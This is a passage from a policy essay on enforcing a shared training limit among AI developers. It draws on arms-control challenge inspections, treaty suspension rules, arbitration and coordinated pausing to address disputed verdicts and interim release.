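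Article 44 doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the facts are open to review. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a certifier's status as a notified body if it fails in its duties, and the European Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. But removing that status doesn't by itself restore a certificate that the certifier wrongly withdrew.

The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, which notified bodies don't certify. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase it. A fined developer would therefore have a clearer route to an independent judge than a company that lost its certificate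 for a face-recognition system.

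## What do arms-control inspections show about contested accusations?

An appeal can only use evidence that somebody has already collected. Arms-control treaties also cover an earlier stage, when one country suspects another of cheating and any proof is inside a site the suspect controls. Some treaties let a country demand a short-notice inspection of that site, called a challenge inspection. A developer that heard about a rival's undeclared training run might want the same right.

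### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member countries from developing, making or keeping chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that members have declared. Article IX of the convention also allows challenge inspections of any site, declared or not. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the main rules in *Article IX* and the detailed timetable in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

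1. Request: any member may ask for an inspection of any place that another member controls. It must name the rule it thinks the other has broken, describe the suspected breach and supply the information behind its concern. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and to its executive council of 41 members.
2. Vote: the council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three-quarters of all its members must agree. The accuser and the accused cannot take part.
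3. Notice: the accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. Access: the inspectors and the accused negotiate the boundary of the site and what the team may see inside it. The accused must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection can then last 84 hours, or longer if the accused agrees.
5. Reports: the team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The accused receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30. The accused may ask the OPCW to keep back confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff should agree wherever possible, but they have the last word.
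6. Review: every member receives the final report, and the accuser and the accused can each add their own assessment. The council considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. If there was abuse, the council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed a hypothetical case. Blocking an inspection request takes 31 of the 41 votes on the Convention's Executive Council. An absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection, so it goes ahead if any 11 members do nothing. The accuser needs only a "concern" and doesn't have to meet a set standard of evidence. That is a weak requirement, but an inspection is also the mildest consequence an accusation can have.

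Diplomats designed this procedure to be fast, but it could still take about 38 days from the inspectors' arrival to the final report if the accused used all the time it was allowed. That would be slow for a limit on AI training, because at the recent rate log-perplexity would fall by about 0.016 in that time, more than the 0.01 overshoot in the running example.

### Inspecting a covered machine

Managed access rules let the inspected country shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The country may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or admit one inspector instead of the whole team. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these rights to conceal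 a violation.

British officials who had run practice inspections at their own government's facilities told the workshop that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. Other participants were less enthusiastic. Inspectors grow suspicious when a host asks to hide a lot, and some of the protections make inspections much less useful.

In the workshop's imaginary case, the accused let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room contained forbidden work, the inspectors had only a one-in-three chance of entering it. Random selection works better when the rooms serve the same purpose and look alike, as storage bunkers do. It would suit rows of identical servers in a data centre but not a company's research teams. Several participants preferred to let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine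 closely.

The OPCW's chemical analysis has a similar weakness. To protect trade secrets, "blinding" software hides some of what the measuring instrument detects. At the strictest of its five settings, the chemist sees only whether a banned chemical is present, not which one it is, how well it matches the reference sample, or whether the instrument is working. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty if a developer's computer reported only whether a model scored above or below 0.70. The workshop's alternative was to analyse samples fully while the host watches. An evaluator could likewise run the complete test on the company's premises while the developer's engineers watch, then take away only the result.

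The accuser may also send an observer, if the accused agrees. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to gather. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to complain of a cover-up. AI developers should leave out the observer role, since an engineer from a competing company would have every reason to behave the same way.

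### Why has nobody asked for one?

No country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

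Fear of being penalized for a false accusation is not a very convincing explanation for governments' reluctance to request inspections. The only penalty the convention mentions is the cost of the inspection, and only for an accuser that abused its right to request one. A mistaken accusation is not necessarily abuse. Governments also make these accusations freely in public. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

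Fear that an inspection would find nothing fits this behaviour better. The workshop participants thought a violator would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. A violator might also clear the site before letting inspectors in. An inspection that finds nothing should therefore change few minds. Suppose the accuser is 70% sure of a violation, and an inspection would detect a real violation only 30% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of a violation falls only to about 62%. But the accused will call the result proof of innocence, and much of the public may believe it. A government can avoid this risk by making the accusation without asking for an inspection.

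The workshop also discussed the danger of exposing intelligence sources and the chance that the accused would demand an inspection in return. Many countries would consider an inspection request "a slap in the face" if it came without private consultations first.

Consultation is easier than inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has 10 days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the accuser can ask again, and the council can have experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, the accuser can request a special session of all the members. The Moscow Times (2021) described these steps when several countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the nerve agent Novichok.

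Five European countries used the same procedure in 2026. In February, the United Kingdom, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said that a rare neurotoxin, epibatidine, had killed Navalny in prison two years earlier. Russia rejected the accusation but offered an expert discussion, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). FDD (2026), an American think tank, urged the five countries to seek a formal OPCW investigation, but on 5 March they requested an explanation instead. At the council, Germany (2026) alleged that Russia had a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme besides Novichok.

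Russia replied on 13 March, within the 10 days (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026), but France sent the council another letter on 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). A deadline can produce an answer but can't ensure that the accuser believes it. Asking for an explanation also warns a violator and gives it time to remove evidence.

Governments seldom explain why they did not act, so nobody can rank these reasons with much confidence. Still, making requests hard to block has clearly not been enough to get members to file them. Disuse also leaves many members unprepared for an inspection. By May 2025, 107 members had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors could use, and 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry. After so long without a request, the first one would seem like an extraordinary accusation,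 even if it required only modest evidence.

The director-general of the OPCW reminded members in October 2025 that its staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative. An AI agreement should not copy this rule. If the intermediary could start its own inspections, a developer could pass on a suspicion without having to accuse anyone publicly. The intermediary could also inspect every member once or twice a year, at short notice and on random dates. An inspection would then not suggest that a company was under suspicion, and a rival's tip could affect where the inspectors looked without anybody else knowing.

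### Thirty votes to begin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite voting rule. An inspection requires approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) contains the main provisions. The official text from the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, adds the rules on reports and abuse.

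| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Accused's chance to explain before the vote | None guaranteed | 72 hours |
| Length of the inspection | 84 hours | 60 days, with up to 70 more if the council agrees |
| Accused's comments on the report | May flag confidential material in the draft | 48 hours to comment; the report includes the comments |
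| Penalty for an abusive request | Possibly part of the cost | Possibly the cost of preparations, and a temporary loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

The stricter rule makes more sense for nuclear tests, because an underground explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas. A worldwide network of sensors can give the council evidence before it votes. A hidden chemical laboratory might produce nothing detectable from outside. A secret training run probably falls in between, since it uses a lot of electricity, but so does ordinary data-centre work.

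The treaty's negotiators disagreed about what evidence a country could use. FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis, explains that some countries wanted to exclude national intelligence because they expected those with the best satellites to use it selectively. The United States insisted on including it and got its way. AI developers might similarly disagree about whether to allow tips from a rival that had recently hired the accused developer's engineers.

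Once the council has approved an inspection, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of the whole council votes to stop them. Drilling at the site needs a separate majority vote. An AI agreement could similarly make the first visit easy and require a further decision before inspectors repeat part of a training run or examine the code.

Neither voting rule would work if six developers copied its fraction. If the accuser and the accused cannot vote, four voters remain. Blocking an inspection would take three-quarters of all six members, which is five votes, so the group could never block one. Under the test-ban fraction, approving an inspection would take four votes, so any one of the four voters could veto it. In a group this small, a neutral person should screen requests.

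The test-ban treaty is not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so its approval rule has never been used either. Other treaties and agencies have led to accusations, and three of those accusations show what can happen when the accused rejects the result.

### North Korea's two locked sites

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985 but did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin full inspections until 1992. It told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites nearby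 that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste could have helped settle the question.

In February 1993, the agency's director-general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. A special inspection resembles a challenge inspection, except that the agency itself makes the request. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had no connection to nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a hostile country. The agency's board looked at the satellite photographs and gave North Korea a month to open the sites.

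On 12 March, North Korea instead announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It blamed American military exercises with South Korea and accused the agency of bias. On 1 April, the board found North Korea noncompliant and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States.

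The inspectors still did not get into the two sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor without letting them select and set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. In October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor, and the two governments put off the dispute over past plutonium for years. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

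The agency's case was fairly strong because it combined two independent kinds of evidence. Nobody has established exactly how much plutonium North Korea had hidden by 1993. North Korea's refusal kept the agency from finding out, and its threat to leave brought it direct talks with the United States. An intermediary that feared a similar exit might soften its verdicts. The members of an AI agreement could at least require an accused developer to keep preserving evidence and admitting inspectors until any pending case ends, even if it has given notice that it is leaving.

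### A missile without a name

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile in violation of the treaty, but didn't identify the missile or explain how it knew.

Russia denied the charge and complained that it was too vague to answer. It also accused the United States of violations, including installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia thought could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty provided a joint commission where the two governments could talk, but no independent body to decide between them.

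American officials maintained that they had given Russia much more detail in private, including where the tests took place and which companies had worked on the missile. They withheld these details from the public to protect their sources. No official publicly identified the missile until late 2017, when one gave its Russian designation, 9M729. In November 2018, the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile. Russia had then flown the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, he said, and the two tests together gave it a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

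Russia now acknowledged the missile but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019, it displayed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign military officers. The United States and its main allies declined to attend, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. A developer that offers a table of scores but won't let anyone run the model is making a similar offer.

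Russia had enough information to answer the charge, if the American account is accurate, but other countries had too little to judge it. NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018, more than four years after the public accusation, although individual governments may have accepted the evidence earlier. Shortly before the declaration, the Dutch government had announced that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. If the Dutch had relied on separate sources, their confirmation was more useful to outsiders than another American assurance.

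The secrecy also let Russia argue publicly that there was no case to answer. More openness probably wouldn't have saved the treaty, because Russia kept denying the violation after Coats gave his explanation, and the United States, which withdrew in August 2019, had its own reasons for wanting to leave. For AI developers, the case supports giving the other members their own early gist, because they must decide whether to keep their promises without the details that the accused may already have.

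### Iran and the vote of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let the agency check the country's nuclear material. Nineteen countries voted for the resolution; Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 abstained and two did not vote. It was the board's first noncompliance finding against Iran in almost 20 years.

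The board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to give credible explanations for traces of uranium at several undeclared sites, and that the agency could not confirm that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. This was narrower than much of the public discussion suggested, since the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, said days later that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The board chose not to refer Iran to the Security Council immediately, which left time for diplomacy.

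Iran called the resolution political and announced that it would open a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military targets the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

Israel had been preparing the attack for months before the vote, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. The vote therefore cannot have caused those preparations, although it may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext.

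Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a law that took effect on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left within days. This followed both the verdict and the bombing, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The bombing probably mattered more, because Iran's parliament passed the law only after the attacks. When the board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran expanded its enrichment but continued to admit inspectors.

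Some inspectors returned in August 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran treated that agreement as void after United Nations sanctions returned later that month. The agency visited undamaged facilities during the autumn but not the bombed enrichment sites. On 20 November, the board demanded information about those sites and Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. The agency was therefore less able to check Iran's uranium at the end of 2025 than before the verdict.

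Inspectors can't control how others use a limited finding. Grossi could explain that missing answers were not proof of a bomb, but he had no say over Israel's plans. If an AI intermediary reported only that a developer had failed to explain some electricity use, a rival could still present this as proof of a secret model. The attestation should therefore state what the intermediary did not find as well as what it did. The agreement should also specify which responses each finding permits, though those terms would bind only its members.

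### Challenge inspections for AI

Proposals to verify AI agreements have borrowed from these treaties, mostly for agreements between governments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that includes challenge inspections. A country would explain its suspicion to the executive council of a new international agency, and a majority of the council would have to approve the inspection. The accused country would then have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

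Majority approval is closer to the test-ban rule than to the chemical weapons rule, and could let the accused's allies block a reasonable request. The searches, though, would close a gap in the chemical weapons rules, which exempt people and personal cars leaving the site. The drafters also seem to expect routine inspections, since they set the limit at 20. Participants in the chemical weapons workshop wanted inspections to be routine, but governments never tried it.

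Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control and its lessons for AI recommended building an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that governments could use to close the gaps later. The history of challenge inspections supports the emphasis on precedents, because chemical weapons inspectors have had the power to conduct them since 1997 but have never set a precedent by using it. Baker and colleagues later suggested treating a refused inspection as a violation in itself. That rule would have helped with North Korea's two sites, because nobody disputed that inspectors had been refused, even though what the sites contained was disputed.

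AI developers differ from countries in several ways, some of which favour an AI agreement. North Korea could turn inspectors away because nobody could force entry without risking a war. A developer is not sovereign and has to obey courts. It can also agree by contract to admit inspectors, to forfeit a deposit if it refuses, and to remain bound for some time after it leaves the agreement. But a government could forbid the inspection, for instance if the site held classified work, and a company has less power than a country to resist such an order.

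The members of an AI agreement would also lack many of the tools that countries use to catch one another cheating. Developers don't own spy satellites, and a company that hacked a rival to check its compliance would be committing a crime. Members would depend more on staff who report violations and on the intermediary's regular access. If that access is good, they may seldom need a challenge inspection, except to look for computing power that a member never declared.

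Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can confirm that a stock of nerve gas is gone by watching workers destroy it, but watching a developer delete a forbidden model doesn't rule out another copy. An inspector could also steal the weights, so it would be safer to run every test on the developer's own machines, with no drives or network connections that could carry the model out.

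A guilty developer might delete the evidence. Traces of uranium or nerve agent can survive for years despite cleaning, but a company could erase the evidence of a training run before an inspector who gave 12 hours' notice arrived. The 108 hours that the chemical weapons rules allow for access would be far too long. Even an unannounced visit may be too late if the company erases its logs every night.

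Part of the solution is to collect evidence before anyone becomes suspicious. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on, which an inspector could later retrieve from a sample of chips. The chips would have to be secure against tampering by developers. Electricity records are cruder evidence, but the utility company keeps its own copy, which the developer can't erase. For declared runs, the intermediary would already hold fingerprints of the saved files. If a developer could no longer produce a file matching its fingerprint, the intermediary could report a failure to preserve evidence without proving what the file contained.

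## Do the other developers stay bound while the verdict is disputed?

Even a fast appeal takes weeks. If the other members stay bound during that time, a developer that really did break the limit extends its head start. If the agreement instead gives them interim release, meaning permission to suspend their own commitments during the dispute, a single false positive can wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping.

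Suppose a violator gains one month of lead over its rivals for every two months of dispute. A six-month appeal then gives it three months of lead, and a 30-day appeal about half a month. The harm from releasing the other developers also depends on how long the appeal takes. In the earlier example, with six compliant developers and a single test, a false verdict occurs in about 11% of quarters. The second row of the table assumes that each verdict suspends the limit until the appeal ends.

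| | Six-month appeal | 30-day appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Lead that a real violator gains if the others stay bound | 3 months | Half a month |
| Share of the time the limit is suspended if verdicts release the others and nobody cheats | 19% | 4% |

A shorter appeal reduces both harms. It also gives a guilty developer less reason to appeal a hopeless case just to gain three more months of lead. But the second row is optimistic, because it assumes that rivals return to the old limit as soon as the appeal ends, and some will have trained models past it by then.

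Even 30 days does some harm, since log-perplexity would fall by about 0.013 in that time at the recent rate. A month of lead may also be worth more now. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they were, as METR estimated in November, a month now brings about as much progress at Anthropic as two months did earlier.

### When may one side stop performing?

International law has rules for this situation, though they bind only states. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980) allows a country to suspend a treaty after a material breach, which includes any violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The definition does not mention the size of the violation, so narrowly missing the limit, as a model at 0.69 does, might still count as a material breach.

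When one country breaches a treaty with many members, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a country specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the violator. Any other member can also suspend it for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since a country that stays disarmed while another rearms is in danger whatever the rest do. A shared limit on training is the same kind of agreement, so under this rule each of the five rivals could claim release on its own.

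The procedure for using this right is slow. A country must notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If any of them objects, the countries must look for a peaceful solution. After 12 months without one, a country can ask for conciliation, which can take another 16 months and ends in a nonbinding report. The convention lets a treaty set its own rules instead, and an AI agreement would need to do so.

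Suspending the INF missile treaty was effectively the first step of leaving it. In February 2019, the United States cited Russia's breach, suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day. Neither country resumed compliance, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

Ordinary contract law would govern an agreement among companies, and it makes suspension risky. In the United States, a material breach by one side generally excuses the other from performing, but a company that stops performing over a breach it has misjudged may be in breach itself. Under the law on sales of goods, a party with reasonable grounds for doubt can take the more cautious step of demanding assurance that the other will perform, and can suspend its own performance until it gets an answer. The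 other side has a reasonable time to reply, up to 30 days.

### Ninety-five flights to Paris

The classic case on retaliation during a dispute arose between France and the United States in 1978. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris six times a week, with passengers changing to a smaller plane in London. France refused, arguing that the two countries' air agreement did not allow the change of plane. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with everyone still on board.

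The next day, the United States proposed binding arbitration, on condition that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. It also prepared to bar Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France barred Pan Am. Lawyers called this a countermeasure, an act that would normally break a country's obligations but is a response to another country's breach.

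The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, one day before the ban was due to begin. The United States dropped its orders, and Pan Am could make 95 flights in each direction by 10 December, the arbitrators' deadline. Pan Am had wanted six flights a week from 1 May, which would have come to 192 by that date, so the compromise gave it just under half.

On 9 December the arbitrators ruled, by two votes to one, that the change of planes was allowed if the service was continuous. They advised unanimously that the American retaliation had been lawful. They wrote that countermeasures should be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach and should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A country may use them before a tribunal is ready to act, but must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration. Once a tribunal can order temporary measures itself,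 the country loses the right to begin new countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal's powers can achieve the same aims.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, built on this award in its rules on state responsibility. A country must stop its countermeasures if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides. It can resume them if the accused country does not take part in the proceedings in good faith. A country that retaliates over a breach that never happened is responsible for its own wrongdoing, even if it sincerely believed there was a breach.

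These conditions would work well among AI developers. If the accused developer stops the disputed training and a panel is hearing the case, the others stay bound, because the accused is no longer adding to its lead. If it carries on training or refuses the re-test, the case for releasing the others is much stronger. A standing panel also helps, because the Commission does not treat a dispute as pending before a specially created tribunal until its members are appointed. Without a standing panel, the accused could prolong the most dangerous period by arguing over whom to appoint.

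The Commission's rules provide a reason not to use release as retaliation at all. Countermeasures may be directed only at the wrongdoer, and do not excuse breaking a promise to a third country. A developer that trained past the limit to retaliate against the accused would also break its promise to the four other members, who have done nothing wrong. Countermeasures need not involve the same obligation that the accused broke, so it would be better to withhold something owed to the accused alone, such as its share of a common fund.

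### Stop the training first

The most attractive intermediate option is to require the accused developer to suspend the disputed activity. Engineers can usually save a training run's state and resume it later, and the chips can do other work in the meantime.

With a 2% chance of a false verdict each quarter, a compliant developer would have to suspend such a run for an average of 2.4 days a year if appeals took 30 days, and about two weeks a year if they took six months. With 30-day appeals, most developers would lose nothing in a typical year, but a few would lose a whole month, which could be painful just before a planned launch. Still, the average loss is modest compared with the benefit of removing most of a violator's reason to delay.

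The order has to cover more than training, because a developer could stop training the disputed model but still use it to write code, generate training examples or help design its successor. It should also cover internal use, except for the tests the dispute requires. It should include copies and close variants, or the company could move the same work to a new run with a different name. Stopping must not count as an admission of guilt, or a compliant developer would have a reason to refuse.

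A cure period gives the accused a fixed time to correct a failure before consequences follow. It is better suited to promises about monitoring, where two weeks might be enough to close a gap. Financial contracts already vary this period by the type of failure. Under the 2002 standard agreement for swaps (contracts to exchange payments), a party has one business day after notice to make a missed payment, but 30 days to correct most other breaches.

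A company that exceeds a training limit can cure the breach only by stopping and sealing the model, and it keeps the knowledge it gained from the model. If the cure period is generous, a company could repeatedly exceed the limit, wait to be caught and then stop. Companies should therefore not be allowed to cure repeated or deliberate breaches, and the deadline for stopping a training run should be hours instead of weeks.

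### Rulings within days

If the accused developer refuses to stop or asks permission to continue, somebody has to decide quickly. In commercial arbitration, an institution can appoint an emergency arbitrator to do this before the main tribunal exists. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, the emergency arbitrator should issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce allows five days. The order is temporary, and the full tribunal can change it.

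A fast order is only useful if the losing party obeys it. In October 2020, an emergency arbitrator told the Indian company Future Retail not to proceed with selling its shops to Reliance, because of a contract with Amazon. Future disputed whether the order was enforceable, and India's Supreme Court did not confirm that it was until August 2021. In early 2022, Reliance took over hundreds of the shops anyway, through their leases. An AI agreement could penalize disobedience automatically, such as through the loss of a deposit, so that no one has to wait for a court.

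The Olympic panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport are faster still, with a 24-hour target. They have sat at every Games since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. The court's *Arbitration Rules applicable to the CAS ad hoc division* let them suspend a decision before hearing from the other side in an extreme emergency.

Tribunals consider three things before suspending a disputed decision: whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, and whether its interests outweigh everyone else's. In 1978 a French court refused Pan Am's request to suspend a ban because the ban would cause no irreparable harm. An accused developer would often lose on the same ground, because it can resume a paused training run. A rival asking to be released from its obligations during the dispute would have a harder case than it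 might expect, because although falling behind is a serious harm, the panel could prevent most of it by ordering the accused developer to stop.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2012) discusses whether other kinds of international arbitration could be as fast as the Olympic panels. One dispute from the 2024 Games shows the danger of making a fast decision final. The American gymnast Jordan Chiles won bronze on floor exercise after her coach challenged her score. Romania objected that the challenge had come four seconds too late. Within days a panel agreed, and the bronze went to Romania's Ana Barbosu (Field Level Media, *Jordan Chiles to resume competing, eyes 2028 Olympics*, 2026).

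In January 2026, the Swiss Supreme Court annulled the CAS award and sent the case back. Evidence discovered shortly after the award could have changed the result, according to Schellenberg Wittmer's *Swiss Supreme Court upholds request for revision of CAS arbitration award* (2026). Black Information Network's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) reported that Chiles was still fighting for the medal in early November, more than two years after the competition, and that Barbosu had been suspended under doping rules.

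The Olympic rules offer a better model for AI, because their panels can grant temporary relief and refer the case to the court's ordinary procedure. An AI panel could likewise order the accused developer to stop within a day, repeat the test within two weeks, and leave arguments about the meaning of the agreement for later. Its first order would be right often enough to justify a pause, and it wouldn't need the greater accuracy required to release everybody from the agreement.

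### Releasing the others only a little

If the accused developer won't stop, the agreement could release the other developers from only the commitment at issue. After a breach of the training limit, for example, they would still have to keep their promises on security, monitoring and inspections. Article 60 allows this by letting a country suspend a treaty in whole or in part.

The members could narrow the release further by letting rivals train only as far as the accused had gone. This limit resembles the equivalence rule in the Air Services award. World Trade Organization arbitrators apply a similar idea when they set the maximum retaliation the winner of a case may request. In the dispute over American support for Boeing, an arbitrator limited the European Union's countermeasures to about $3.99 billion a year, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group.

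A matching limit does more for commercial fairness than for safety. As many as six models could pass 0.70 instead of one, and the members presumably chose 0.70 because they feared models above that level. The limit would also reveal to rivals roughly how good the accused developer's model is.

Matching works better for promises whose suspension is mainly a commercial matter, such as an agreed delay before releasing a product.

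Releasing the other developers only after a first-stage review would prevent most of the accidental damage, because a verdict confirmed by a second independent test is far more likely to be right. If the re-test takes a week, the other developers lose little by waiting for it. For verification tools that can also enforce rules, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A similar rule here could require both the intermediary and the panel to agree before anyone's obligations lapse.

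Compensation can repair some of the harm from a wrongful suspension. American federal courts usually require a company that wants a preliminary injunction to post security, which compensates the other side if the injunction was wrongly granted. Making the intermediary pay would give it another reason to stay silent about violations, so a fund that all members pay into is better.

The amounts seem manageable. If a suspension leaves 100,000 chips idle for 30 days, at $2 per chip per hour, it costs $144 million. Six compliant developers would face about one false verdict every two years between them, so each would have to contribute around $12 million a year. Developers that used the chips for other work would need less compensation. The fund should not cover lost profits, because they would be enormous and estimates of them would be mostly guesswork.

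### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed an early design for this kind of cooperation. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the others would pause related work once they heard. They would then study the danger, take precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

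The paper describes four versions, in which developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, share a single auditor, or obey a law. The shared auditor would test several developers' models, and the developers would all agree to pause if any model failed. This auditor resembles the intermediary, but a model can fail a test without any developer having broken a promise.

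Under coordinated pausing, a failed test makes the other developers stop, whereas a noncompliance verdict with interim release lets them go ahead. A false positive under coordinated pausing therefore wastes everyone's time but does not start a race. The rivals do have a reason to contest the result, since they lose time over a model they didn't build. A developer that wanted to slow its competitors might even welcome failing a test. Alaga and Schuett also identified competition law as a serious obstacle to coordinated pausing.

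Later proposals focus more on measurement and legislation. Like coordinated pausing, Pachocki's "common limits" would make progress wait for safety work. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) was eager to work on shared measures but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that developers could adopt individually. On that reading, one company's breach would not release another, which is also the case under the White House accord.

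*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies under the same legal limit would largely avoid the dilemma of whether to stay bound, because one company's violation wouldn't release the others. The dilemma would return if developers in another country were exempt.

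Some of the necessary checking may come before any agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and monitor measures such as the company's allocation of computing power. Anthropic still treats coordination between developers on pacing as hypothetical, but expects those measures to change if it happens.

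### Undoing a pause, undoing a training run

A developer that paused because of a wrong verdict can restart its run and receive money for the idle chips, but it can't recover the month it lost. Customers may have signed with a competitor in that time, and researchers may have left. But these are losses to one company, and the panel can limit them by deciding quickly.

A training run is much harder to reverse if the verdict was right. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Deletion takes a product off the market, but a frontier developer would still have its engineers' knowledge, and might keep code the model wrote or smaller models trained on its answers. A deletion order should also cover that code and those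 smaller models, although tracing them all would be difficult.

The agreement could offset some of the violator's lead by making it wait. A violator that gained six weeks could be required to observe the limit for six weeks longer than everyone else once the safety milestone is reached. Its rivals could then catch up without training past the limit early. The delay would not make the violator's model less dangerous in the meantime, and nobody could measure the lead precisely.

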